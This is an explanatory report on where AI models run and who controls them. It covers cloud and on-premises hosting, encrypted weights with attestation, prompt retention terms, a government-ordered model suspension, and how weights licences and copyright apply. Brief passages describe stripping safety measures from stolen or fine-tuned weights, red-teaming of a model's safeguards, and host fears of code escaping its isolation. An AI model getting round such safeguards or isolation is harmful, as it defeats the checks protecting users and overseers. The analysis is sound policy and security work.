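# Licences, service guarantees and access control for AI models that run outside their developer's systems

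## Where an AI model runs and who controls it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Gillin (2026) writes in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that for the first three years of the boom in these programs, companies picked the strongest model and sent every request to the firm that had trained it. By December 2026, models also ran in other companies' data centres, on racks inside customers' own buildings, and on the computers of anyone who had downloaded them. A company that trains models has three ways to influence what happens on machines it does not operate. Licences and terms of use grant and limit permission. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contractual promise of measured performance, with a stated remedy if the provider misses it. Technical controls are hardware and software measures against theft and misuse.

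### Weights, inference and the ways to reach a model

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good outputs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, puts the number of weights in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. The weights are stored in files, and a copy works exactly as well as the original, so anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model.

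Running a trained model is called inference. The computer combines the user's input, the prompt, with the model's weights in a long series of matrix multiplications to produce an output. These multiplications normally need unencrypted values. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on numbers without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale. So while the model is answering, the prompt, the weights and the output all have to exist in readable form somewhere in the machine. Without special precautions, the people who administer that machine can read all three, which causes most of the problems with running a model on someone else's computer.

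Most customers never handle a model's weights. Their software sends prompts through an application programming interface (API) to a model that someone else runs, and gets outputs back. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on new material such as a hospital's discharge letters, changes the weights. A developer or a cloud company can fine-tune a model for a customer without handing the weights over, but the consultancy Thoughtworks points out that the customer loses the fine-tuned version when the provider retires the base model.

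The developer is the company that trained the model, the host is the company that runs it for others, and the customer is the organisation that uses it. One organisation can hold several of these roles. Anthropic is both developer and host when a customer uses its API, and a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own server does the host's work for itself. *Primary Roles*, part of NVIDIA's guidance on protecting models in customers' data centres, divides the work further, separating the platform operator, who runs the machines, from the supplier of the software that checks them.

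Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, subject to its licence. The developer of a closed model does not publish the weights. Open weight is different from open source. According to *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, open-source software generally comes under standard licences that grant broad rights, while open-weight models often carry custom terms on commercial use, redistribution and attribution.

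Open-weight and closed models can each run on a cloud company's servers or on a customer's own premises. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of the traffic through one widely used gateway, run by the software company Vercel, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. This is a large shift in which models firms choose, but it is poor evidence of how many firms run models themselves, because requests that pass through a gateway usually go to a model that another company hosts.

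### Five settings

The arrangements on offer fall into five settings, and from each to the next the developer has less say over the machine.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model on servers it controls, and nobody else holds the weights. The developer can see the prompts, within any limits agreed with the customer, and can update or withdraw the model or cut off a customer it suspects of abuse.

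When a model runs on a third-party cloud, another company sits between the developer and the customer. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, sells access to models from several developers. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developers have no access to those accounts, so they normally cannot see logs, prompts or answers.

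Contract terms can restore the developer's view of prompts and outputs. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use it only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, to be kept for 30 days and subject to human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Data for every earlier model had stayed inside AWS. AWS told customers that Anthropic would also require 30-day retention for future models of similar or higher capability. The rule for OpenAI's closed models is milder. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automatic filter has flagged, and eligible customers can ask for zero data retention, under which AWS stores no prompts or responses after answering. Anthropic has since loosened its terms to let customers keep the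 30-day store in their own cloud under their own encryption keys, according to 24.kg's *Собственное облако клиента. Новую систему защиты данных представила Anthropic*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

Data-sovereignty law or industry rules prevent some customers from sending certain data off their premises. Cloud companies install and operate their own equipment inside these customers' buildings, and the customers supply space and power. AWS calls its version AI Factories, and Claude became available there on 2 December 2026, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) also lists OpenAI's models. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models in customers' data centres on a system with a connected version and an air-gapped one, which has no link to outside networks.

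Amazon says that its hardware gives AWS staff no access to prompts during inference, and that model developers have no access either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic noted in 2025 that outsiders can find such restrictions hard to verify, but added that a third party had verified the AWS system as it stood then.

In the next arrangement, the customer operates the hardware instead of a cloud company, and the weights are encrypted. In NVIDIA's published design, the developer delivers the model fully encrypted to machines that contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read. Before the model can start, the hardware produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of which chip and software are running. A key service checks this evidence and provides the decryption key only if the evidence passes, a step called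 key release. The weights then become readable only inside the TEE.

The developer controls the keys, and the customer decides what goes into the model, where the answers go and what anyone may log. Deepgram, a speech-AI company, protects its voice models this way with the security firm Fortanix, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. NVIDIA sells the chips and so has an interest in promoting the method, but its *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that the operator can still refuse to start the workload or terminate it, and that isolation does not address vulnerabilities in the application itself.

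The customer has the most control when the developer hands over the weights in full, usually by publishing them. The customer can then keep every prompt in-house, but it also takes over work that a host would otherwise do. Cooley lists access controls, usage monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content and fixing vulnerabilities. A customer that does not want this work can pay a managed inference provider to run the same weights, but an outside party then handles its prompts.

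Thoughtworks defines control over a model by asking who runs the computation and who can see it, stop it or change it. The table applies those questions to each setting and adds the question of who can copy the weights, which matters most to a developer.

| Where the model runs | Who can see prompts | Who can copy the weights | Who can change the model | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
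| Developer's own servers | Customer and developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Third-party cloud | Customer; host, unless it locks out its own staff; developer, where its terms require sharing | Developer and host | Developer supplies new versions, host installs them | Host; developer, by withdrawing the model |
| Cloud company's equipment in the customer's building | Customer; host, unless it locks out its own staff | Developer and host | Developer supplies new versions, host installs them | Host; customer, by cutting the power; developer, through the host |
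| Encrypted weights on the customer's hardware | Customer | Developer alone, as long as the hardware protection holds | Developer, by shipping a new release | Customer; developer, by refusing the key at the next start |
| Weights handed over in full | Customer, and any host it hires | Anyone who has the files | Anyone who has the files | Customer, or the host it hires |

A developer can have less control over the computer that runs its model and still have better protection against copying. A host in the ordinary cloud holds a working copy of the model, so the developer relies on that company's contract, reputation and internal security. A hospital with encrypted weights has the machine in its own basement but cannot copy the model if the hardware works as intended. The drawback, shown in the column on prompts, is that the developer no longer sees any of the hospital's prompts.

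### Permission, promise and enforcement

Suppose a hospital wants to run a model on its own site to summarise patient records. The developer's licence lets the hospital run the model for its clinical staff but forbids using the outputs to train a competing model, a restriction Cooley finds in some open-weight licences. The licence determines what the hospital is permitted to do, and a court can consult it afterwards.

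Unlike a licence, which gives permission to use a model, a service-level agreement (SLA) is a promise about the service. A host that runs the equipment might promise 99.9% availability, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If it misses the target, it usually owes the customer a service credit, which reduces the bill. This gives the host a reason to keep the machine running, but the hospital ward still gets no summaries during an outage. A hospital that downloads the weights and runs the model itself has a licence but no SLA, because nobody else has promised to keep the model available.

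Enforcement concerns what the hospital's administrators could do if they ignored the licence. If the full weights are on an ordinary server, an administrator can copy the files to a disk and give them to a research partner. Under the same licence, an administrator cannot make a usable copy if the weights are encrypted and the key is confined to protected memory.

Acts that the licence forbids can therefore be easy to carry out. If the hospital has the full weights, it can train a rival model on the outputs with some computing time and a few scripts. The developer sees none of the traffic, so it may never find out, though the licence gives it a claim if it does.

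Technical controls can also block uses that a licence permits. If the hospital's technicians update the software on the machine with the encrypted weights, and the new configuration no longer matches the approved measurements, the key service does not release the key and the licensed model will not start. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock blocks a request and returns an error when the customer's retention setting conflicts with what the model requires. A hospital that has chosen zero retention can therefore have its requests to Fable 5 blocked despite holding a valid contract for the model.

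Access controls also block people who are entitled to use a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order did not cover Americans, but they lost access too, because the only quick enough control was to disable the models for all customers.

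### What developers and customers fear

Developers worry about theft and misuse, which call for different defences. Theft means that someone gets a copy of the weights, and the developer cannot get that copy back. NVIDIA names theft by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for model providers. Misuse means that someone with legitimate access gets the model to help with something harmful, such as breaking into computers, without taking the weights.

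Theft of a model's weights can lead to misuse, because some of the developer's safeguards work outside the weights. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted. Anthropic also uses a safety classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests. A thief who took only the weights would have the model without the classifier.

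Defences against theft can weaken defences against misuse. Encrypting the weights inside a customer's data centre makes theft harder, but the same design keeps the developer from seeing the prompts, its best evidence of misuse. Retaining prompts for 30 days helps the developer catch misuse but requires the customer to give up some secrecy. Safeguards that need no stored data also have limits. Anthropic said that outside and internal testers had attacked Fable 5's protections for thousands of hours without finding a method that bypassed them broadly, but it still suspected that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant. It also acknowledged complaints from many users that the safeguards were too broad.

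The customer worries about exposed data and lost service. If a hospital's data is exposed, an administrator at the host, a reviewer at the developer or an attacker who has broken into either company could see patient records. NVIDIA describes a three-way distrust, since the owner of the machines also has to worry that a developer's software contains malicious code or tries to break out of its allotted space.

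Customers can lose access to a model without warning. Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and had to shut the models off at once. Buying through another company's cloud did not protect customers. When Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July, it was still promising to bring the model back on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform as quickly as possible. National Law Review advised companies to search their internal tools, automated agents and routing rules for calls to the suspended models, because a firm can depend on a model in systems that no employee logs in to.

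Ordinary model retirements are slower, but they can still come sooner than a customer expects. Thoughtworks cites a provider that gave 92 days' notice before shutting down two model families, although its stated minimum was six months. A hospital that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it after the developer drops it, for as long as the hospital's staff can keep the server secure and working.

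## What a licence to model weights permits

A weights licence sets out what a person who has a model's weights may do with them. The titles of these licences are a poor guide to their contents, so it is safer to classify them by their clauses. For example, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, and Mistral AI, a French developer, have each published a "modified MIT" licence. Moonshot's requires the largest commercial products to show the model's name on screen, while Mistral's grants no rights to companies above a certain revenue.

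Most published weights come with one of four kinds of licence. A permissive licence lets anyone do almost anything with the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. A use-restricted licence grants similar rights but forbids listed purposes. A scale-gated licence has a clause that applies only above a stated number of users or amount of revenue. A non-commercial licence allows research or private use but not business use.

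A single licence can combine these kinds of restriction. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models has both a list of forbidden uses and a user threshold. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a newsletter survey of new models, reports a similar combination in the licence of MiniMax M3, a Chinese model.

### Permissive licences

The MIT licence lets anyone who obtains a copy "deal in the Software without restriction", which includes changing it, selling it and passing it on under other terms. The only condition is that copies keep the copyright notice and the permission text. A hospital that fine-tunes an MIT-licensed model on its own discharge letters can keep the result private, publish it or sell it without paying the developer. The developer gives no warranty, so the hospital has no promise to rely on if the model writes an incorrect summary. The Llama, Kimi and Mistral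 licences contain similar disclaimers.

Apache 2.0, the standard licence of the Apache Software Foundation, includes an explicit patent licence, which ends for anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent. It also requires people who distribute changed files to mark them as changed.

The MIT licence covers "software and associated documentation files" and doesn't mention weights. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 defines the software to include weights, parameters, configuration files and training code. The permission in Mistral's licence refers directly to the weights.

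The terms can also depend on where a customer downloads the files. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published GLM-5.3 in August 2026 with a custom licence and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash with the plain MIT licence. The Italian IT firm noze checked both on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing weights, and its *GLM-5.3* lists Flash as MIT, as does the newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash*, a page in the chip company's software catalogue, also mentions the MIT licence but puts use of the model under NVIDIA's own Open Model Agreement. A hospital that wants only the MIT terms can download the files from Z.ai's page.

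### Forbidden uses

The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are use-restricted licences that grant broad rights to use and modify a model but forbid a list of uses. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same list on the recipient. The research collaboration BigScience released its language model BLOOM under one of these licences in 2022.

Meta lists prohibited uses of Llama 4 in a separate acceptable-use policy, which the licence makes part of the agreement. The text in the public database ScanCode LicenseDB, *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*, bans using the model for crimes such as terrorism and child exploitation, and for some lawful activities, including military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure. It also forbids users to remove the model's safety measures, which the MIT licence does not. Fine-tuning Llama 4 until it stops refusing dangerous requests is therefore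 a breach.

Several of these bans could affect the hospital. The policy forbids processing people's health information without the legal right to do so, which a hospital will normally have for its own patients. It also forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine, which should not be a problem if the hospital's doctors review the summaries. The ban on uses involving critical infrastructure is harder to interpret. The US government counts healthcare among its critical infrastructure sectors, and the ban appears under a heading about activities that risk death or bodily harm, which a summary that leaves out an allergy could cause. Meta probably did not intend to stop hospitals from summarising records, but the policy does not define critical infrastructure, so the hospital's lawyers have to decide whether the ban applies.

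A licence can also exclude users by location. Meta does not give companies whose principal place of business is in the European Union any rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal, so a hospital in Lyon has no permission to download and run them. It may use a product that another company has built on them, because the exclusion does not apply to end users of such products.

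Licensees promise not to use Llama 4, "or allow others to use" it, for the listed purposes. A firm that sells access to Llama 4 so takes on some responsibility for what its customers do, and it needs its own terms of use to pass the restrictions on.

Some licences also restrict the use of a model's outputs. Llama 2's licence, as copied in ScanCode LicenseDB, forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta later dropped the ban. The Llama 4 licence lets a company train another model on Llama's outputs, but if the company distributes that model, the model's name must begin with "Llama".

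### Non-commercial licences

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 for research only, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, and has allowed commercial use since Llama 2. It has continued to use narrower licences for experimental work. Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) announced code-completion models under a "non-commercial, research-only license" and released parts of Chameleon, a model that handles text and images, for research only.

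Under a research-only licence, a company of any size may run experiments on the model but may not build a product on it. A hospital could probably test how accurately the model summarises old records, but it could not give the summaries to doctors who are treating patients. If the licence barred only commercial use, a charitable hospital might argue that its care is not commercial. A hospital that bills patients or insurers would have a weaker case.

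### Scale gates

Meta introduced the best-known licence restriction based on a company's number of users with Llama 2 in July 2023. Fortune (2023) called the clause little-noticed and interpreted it as a move to lock out rivals. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) has the same rule. A company must ask Meta for a licence if its products and those of its affiliates together had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta may refuse for any reason, and the company has no rights until Meta grants a licence.

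Llama 4 came out on 5 April 2025, so the relevant month is March 2025, and later changes in size have no effect. A company that was below the threshold that month keeps its rights to Llama 4 even if it reaches a billion users in 2027, while a company that was above it stays excluded even if it has since lost half its users. Users are counted again for each version, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) contains the same clause with a release date of 25 September 2024.

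Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, has a much less restrictive licence. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces the licence, which is the MIT text plus one paragraph. A commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 on its user interface, but a company doesn't lose the right to use the model by growing past either threshold.

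Moonshot went further with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the company stopped calling the licence a modified MIT licence and added a condition for firms that sell Model as a Service. Moonshot defines this as giving a third party access to run or fine-tune a model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition excludes services that only relay requests to a model hosted elsewhere, and end-user products that contain the model only within specific features.

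A Model as a Service firm needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 "for any commercial purpose" if the firm and its affiliates have combined revenue, from any source, of more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. A supermarket chain that began selling access to the model would be above the threshold from the first sale. It would also need the agreement to use the model in a customer-service chatbot.

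Kimi K3's licence keeps K2's display requirement, with the new model's name. Moonshot exempts internal use from both conditions, along with anyone who uses the model through its own products or hosts it has certified.

Z.ai used nearly the same wording for GLM-5.3 a month later but set the threshold at $10 billion, 500 times as high. A Model as a Service firm above that threshold must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. The clause quoted by Brand and Lambert lets Z.ai "reasonably" determine the scope and method of the review. Unlike Moonshot, Z.ai does not ask for a separate commercial agreement.

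Devstral 2, a coding model that Mistral released in December 2025, has the broadest revenue restriction of these. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) gives no rights to a company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. This applies whether the company sells access to the model, builds it into a product or only lets its own programmers use it. VentureBeat also reads the clause as covering internal use. The restriction extends to modified versions and to copies obtained from third parties. A company above the threshold can ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse, or use the model on Mistral's own servers.

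Mistral's test is based on revenue in the preceding month, so a company can gain and lose its rights repeatedly. If a retailer earns $15 million in most months and $30 million in December, the licence, read literally, allows it to use Devstral 2 in December, forbids it in January and allows it again in February. The clause also counts the revenue of a person's employer, so an engineer at a large bank may have no right to use the model for a hobby project at home. Mistral may not have intended either result. The drafting seems hasty, since one sentence refers to a "restriction in (b)" and the licence has no part (b).

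### Three companies under five licences

Three example companies illustrate the differences. The first is a hospital that earns $40 million a month and runs the model on its own servers. Only its staff read the output. The second is a hosting firm that earns $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month, by selling API access to models. The third makes a coding app, earns $25 million a month and runs the model itself. All three are outside the European Union, have no affiliates and have far fewer than 100 million users.

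| Licence and threshold | Hospital | Hosting firm | Coding app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4: 700 million monthly users | Allowed, within the acceptable-use policy | Allowed; must show "Built with Llama" and hold customers to the policy | Allowed, within the policy; must show "Built with Llama" |
| Kimi K2: 100 million monthly users or $20 million a month, per product | Allowed; display duty unclear | Allowed | Allowed; must show "Kimi K2" |
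| Kimi K3: $20 million in 12 months for Model as a Service firms; K2's thresholds for display | Allowed | Needs an agreement with Moonshot | Allowed; must show "Kimi K3" |
| GLM-5.3: $10 billion in 12 months for Model as a Service firms | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Devstral 2: $20 million in the preceding month for any company | Not allowed without a commercial licence | Allowed | Not allowed without a commercial licence |

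Under a plain MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, all three companies could go ahead. Under a research-only licence, none of them could.

The hosting firm is above Moonshot's revenue threshold but well below Mistral's, although both are $20 million. Moonshot counts a year's revenue and Mistral counts a month's, which works out at $240 million a year. The firm may still have trouble selling Devstral 2 to large customers, because Mistral's restriction also applies when a third party supplies the model. If sending prompts to a hosted copy counts as exercising rights under the licence, a large bank that buys access from the firm needs its own permission from Mistral.

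For the coding app, Kimi K3's definition of Model as a Service matters most. Users can type whatever they like, which gives them some control over the inputs, but the app falls outside the definition because it embeds the model's abilities in specific features or in a harness, the software that surrounds a model with instructions and tools. If the company also sold a plain API to the model, it would be running a Model as a Service business with $300 million in yearly revenue, and it would need Moonshot's agreement for the app too. It is less clear whether the app would still fall outside the definition if it let customers replace the built-in instructions and adjust the model's settings. The company could avoid the display duty by buying access from a certified host.

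The hospital's duty under the Kimi K2 licence depends on what counts as its product. If the product is patient care, the hospital earns more than $20 million a month from a service that uses the model, and the licence has no exception for internal use. The hospital might then have to display "Kimi K2" on the screen where doctors read the summaries, which would be easy. The Kimi K3 licence removes the doubt as long as the summaries stay inside the hospital.

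Moonshot defines internal use as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. A patient who receives a discharge letter drafted by Kimi K3 is arguably a third party. The display duty might then apply to the hospital, but the hospital would still not need an agreement, since it does not sell access to a model.

### Open source and open weight

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that approves software licences, maintains the Open Source Definition. The two most relevant of its ten criteria forbid a licence from discriminating against any person or group and from restricting anyone's use of the software in a particular field, including business. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet the definition.

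Licences that ban military or commercial use fail the definition's test on fields of use, and Mistral's exclusion of larger companies fails the test on discrimination. noze explains that GLM-5.3 also falls outside the definition because a clause in its licence makes one kind of use depend on Z.ai's discretionary approval. The clause affects very few firms, but the definition makes no allowance for a high threshold.

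Kimi K2's display duty is a closer case. ScanCode LicenseDB classes the licence as permissive, but Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, says it does not comply with the definition in a July 2025 post collected in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (Willison, 2026). The duty takes away no rights, but it treats large companies differently from small ones.

Developers do not always use the term "open source" in the Initiative's sense. Mistral AI's *Introducing* (2025), the launch announcement for Devstral 2, called both that model and the smaller Devstral Small 2 "open-source and permissively licensed". The description fits the smaller model, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, but not the larger one. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling Kimi K3 "open weight" instead.

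An open source licence on the weights does not make a whole AI system open source. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI, which requires the training code and detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, has an Apache 2.0 licence. Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, called this a true open source licence but said the model was not fully open source because Meta had released only the weights (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

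### Google's and Meta's move to Apache 2.0

Brand and Lambert wrote in September 2026 that Western developers were adopting open licences and that Google and Meta had both switched to Apache 2.0. This is right for Google's open-weight models. Google announced on 2 April that Gemma 4 was the first of its Gemma family with that licence (*Gemma 4*, 2026). It said the change was for clarity, since developers would no longer have to work through "prescriptive terms of service". The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, or weights. Google's more capable Gemini models remain closed.

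Meta's switch was partial. It released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 10 August 2026. *Muse Glimmer* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, identifies the model as Meta's first release under Apache 2.0. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model on 15 October.

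According to Financial Express's *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business that earns more than $20 million over 12 months, counting affiliates, must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before it offers that larger model, Muse Spark Open, through an API. The hosting firm in the table would need Meta's agreement, just as it needs Moonshot's for Kimi K3. Going by the same article, the hospital could run the model for its own staff without a fee.

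Meta, Mistral and Z.ai have each released a smaller model under a permissive licence and restricted a larger one. Not every developer follows this pattern. Brand and Lambert recall that the Chinese company DeepSeek started with a custom licence for its V3 model and switched to MIT with R1, after which many Chinese developers chose MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025. In late 2026, Financial Express still described DeepSeek's models as permissively licensed, with no revenue ceiling for hosts.

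### The case for scale gates

The main argument is that training a large model is expensive, and once the weights are public, any cloud company can sell access without paying the developer. Interconnected, a technology blog, explains Moonshot's licence this way. Moonshot lacked the computers to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3 and had to pause new sign-ups after the launch. It needed other companies to host the model, and the gate lets it claim a share of what they earn.

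Early prices fit that account. On the day of the release, Willison found seven hosts offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and $15 per million output tokens. Hosts that owe a share of their revenue have less room to undercut the developer. But the matching prices do not prove that such deals exist, because Kimi K3 is very large and expensive for anyone to run.

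A licence that makes cloud companies pay for the right to sell a model may also persuade a developer to publish weights that it would otherwise keep private. Interconnected contrasts Moonshot with Alibaba, which had experimented with offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud. Alibaba has since published the weights of its biggest Qwen models too, and Brand and Lambert report that the 2.4-trillion-parameter version came with a custom licence. The hospital benefits from such a licence because it can run a strong model at no charge.

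The other argument concerns safety, since Z.ai's review gives it a chance to examine the largest hosts before they sell access to GLM-5.3. Z.ai had held back the model's weights for a time because of the risk from its strong hacking skills. The largest hosts reach the most customers, so a few reviews could cover a large share of hosted use.

The review does little to prevent misuse, though. noze counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 by 2 September, eight days after its release, and found that volunteers had already published compressed versions for smaller computers. The review doesn't cover a criminal who runs one of those copies at home, because that isn't a Model as a Service business. It also doesn't cover the hosting firm in the table, although that firm could sell access to anyone. The companies above $10 billion are also the ones most likely to have large security teams already.

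### The case against scale gates

Gated licences are harder to interpret than standard ones. Brand and Lambert note that Z.ai does not define "affiliates" in the English text of its licence, while the term in the Chinese text is defined in Chinese law. A host that is part of a large conglomerate or has a large investor may not know whose revenue to count. It also cannot know in advance what the security review will involve. Z.ai has to be reasonable about the review, whereas Meta and Mistral reserve sole discretion over whether to grant a licence at all. noze tells ordinary Italian companies that GLM-5.3 works like an MIT-licensed model in practice, but advises them to record the clause in their compliance files anyway.

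Licences differ widely in the threshold at which they count a company as "large". Interconnected calls Moonshot's $20 million threshold for Kimi K3 "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. The Kimi K3 licence therefore requires nearly every host to sign a contract, while the GLM-5.3 licence requires this of only a handful of the world's biggest companies.

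Signing a contract with Moonshot also exposes hosts to government action. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and export-control expert, who doubts that American courts would clearly allow the government to ban the use of freely downloaded Chinese weights, since a download may count as an exempt transfer of information. A commercial agreement with Moonshot is much easier to classify as a transaction. The US Commerce Department can block some technology transactions with companies from countries it treats as adversaries. The government could also place Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would require American hosts to stop dealing with it. A hospital that runs Kimi K3 internally signs nothing with Moonshot, so this argument does not apply to it.

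Competition limits what developers can demand. Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's licence had become a liability for Meta because good alternatives existed, and that its limits could be the deciding factor for choosing another model. By 2 September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which has an MIT licence, had 441,348 downloads, nearly five times as many as GLM-5.3. The licence may have contributed, but Flash also has fewer than half as many parameters and runs on cheaper hardware, which could explain the gap on its own.

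## When a licence to model weights can be enforced

Developers sometimes present a licence as a safeguard against misuse. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the government on technology policy, asked companies about the risks and benefits of open models. In its answer, Meta pointed to its acceptable-use policy for Llama 2, which "prohibits specific high risk use cases". Henderson and Lemley (2024) cite this answer in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* as an example of the industry's optimism about private enforcement. They think this optimism is mostly unjustified.

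A licence can stop a misuser only if the developer has a legal right to rely on, the terms apply to the misuser, somebody notices the breach, and a court can order an effective remedy. Suppose a fraudster fine-tunes Llama 4 to write any scam letter on request. The fraudster has broken Meta's policy by committing a crime and by removing the model's safety measures, but can still escape enforcement if any of these four conditions fails.

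### Copyright in the weights

Copyright would give the developer the strongest basis for enforcing a licence. A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, including people it has never dealt with. If copyright does not cover weights, a downloader does not need the developer's permission to copy them, and the licence's conditions become much harder to enforce.

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think that US copyright does not protect weights in most cases. Copyright requires a human author. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office said that a person must have exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its traditional elements of authorship. It compared someone who prompts an image generator to a client who gives instructions to a commissioned artist. Training a model is similar,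 because engineers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

The Copyright Act also does not protect any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation", and courts have used this exclusion to deny protection to the purely functional parts of software. Weights are arguably purely functional too, because they determine how a computer turns an input into an output.

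The best counterargument compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. People cannot normally read object code either, yet a US appeals court ruled in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying it infringes copyright. Most defendants in the cases about function had copied only part of a program, such as its interface, and written the rest themselves, whereas someone who downloads a model copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, but weights are not translated from any human text.

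Henderson and Lemley's reply is strong for a large model trained on much of the internet, but weaker for a small model that its makers fine-tuned on examples they wrote by hand, because human choices shape far more of the result. They acknowledge that researchers have trained models to take particular political viewpoints, but consider this control as abstract as writing a prompt.

A developer could instead claim copyright in its collection of training data and argue that the weights contain it. US law protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, and scraping everything available does not qualify. Deliberate filtering might qualify, but the weights would still not resemble the dataset closely enough to count as an adaptation of it.

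*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) argues that the European Union's *sui generis* right, which rewards investment rather than creativity, could protect weights. The right covers databases, which the 1996 directive defines as collections of independent items that users can access individually. Weights fit this definition poorly because a single weight has no meaning on its own. The right also belongs only to makers based in the Union, so it might protect Mistral's weights but not Moonshot's.

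Franceschelli and colleagues also describe training as a form of compression, which would make the weights a copy or adaptation of the training data. Copyright would then cover the weights, but the rights would belong to the people who wrote the training texts. A developer could avoid this problem by training its model to memorise works that it owns. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would argue in court that its weights are a copy or adaptation of the training data, because authors make the same argument when they sue AI companies.

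The program that runs the weights probably qualifies for copyright, but this gives developers little control over the model because users can load the same files in many other programs.

There is no settled precedent on when a licence to model weights can be enforced, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which considers copyright in weights less likely than copyright in source code. Michael Dolan, a senior lawyer at the Linux Foundation, which hosts open source projects, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a weights file is "basically data". Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, nevertheless considers Apache 2.0 a good licence for weights.

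Uncertainty about whether copyright covers model weights matters little under a permissive licence. If copyright covers the weights, the licence gives a hospital permission to use them, and if it does not, the hospital needs no permission. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW 1.1 licence, released in May 2026, removes more of the doubt for users by granting copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights in one document. It does not help a developer that wants to forbid certain uses, because it is also permissive.

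### Terms that copyright would not enforce

Copyright would not make every term in a weights licence enforceable. US courts distinguish between conditions on the permission to copy and separate promises, called covenants. Someone who breaks a condition loses that permission, so the owner can sue for infringement, whereas breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract.

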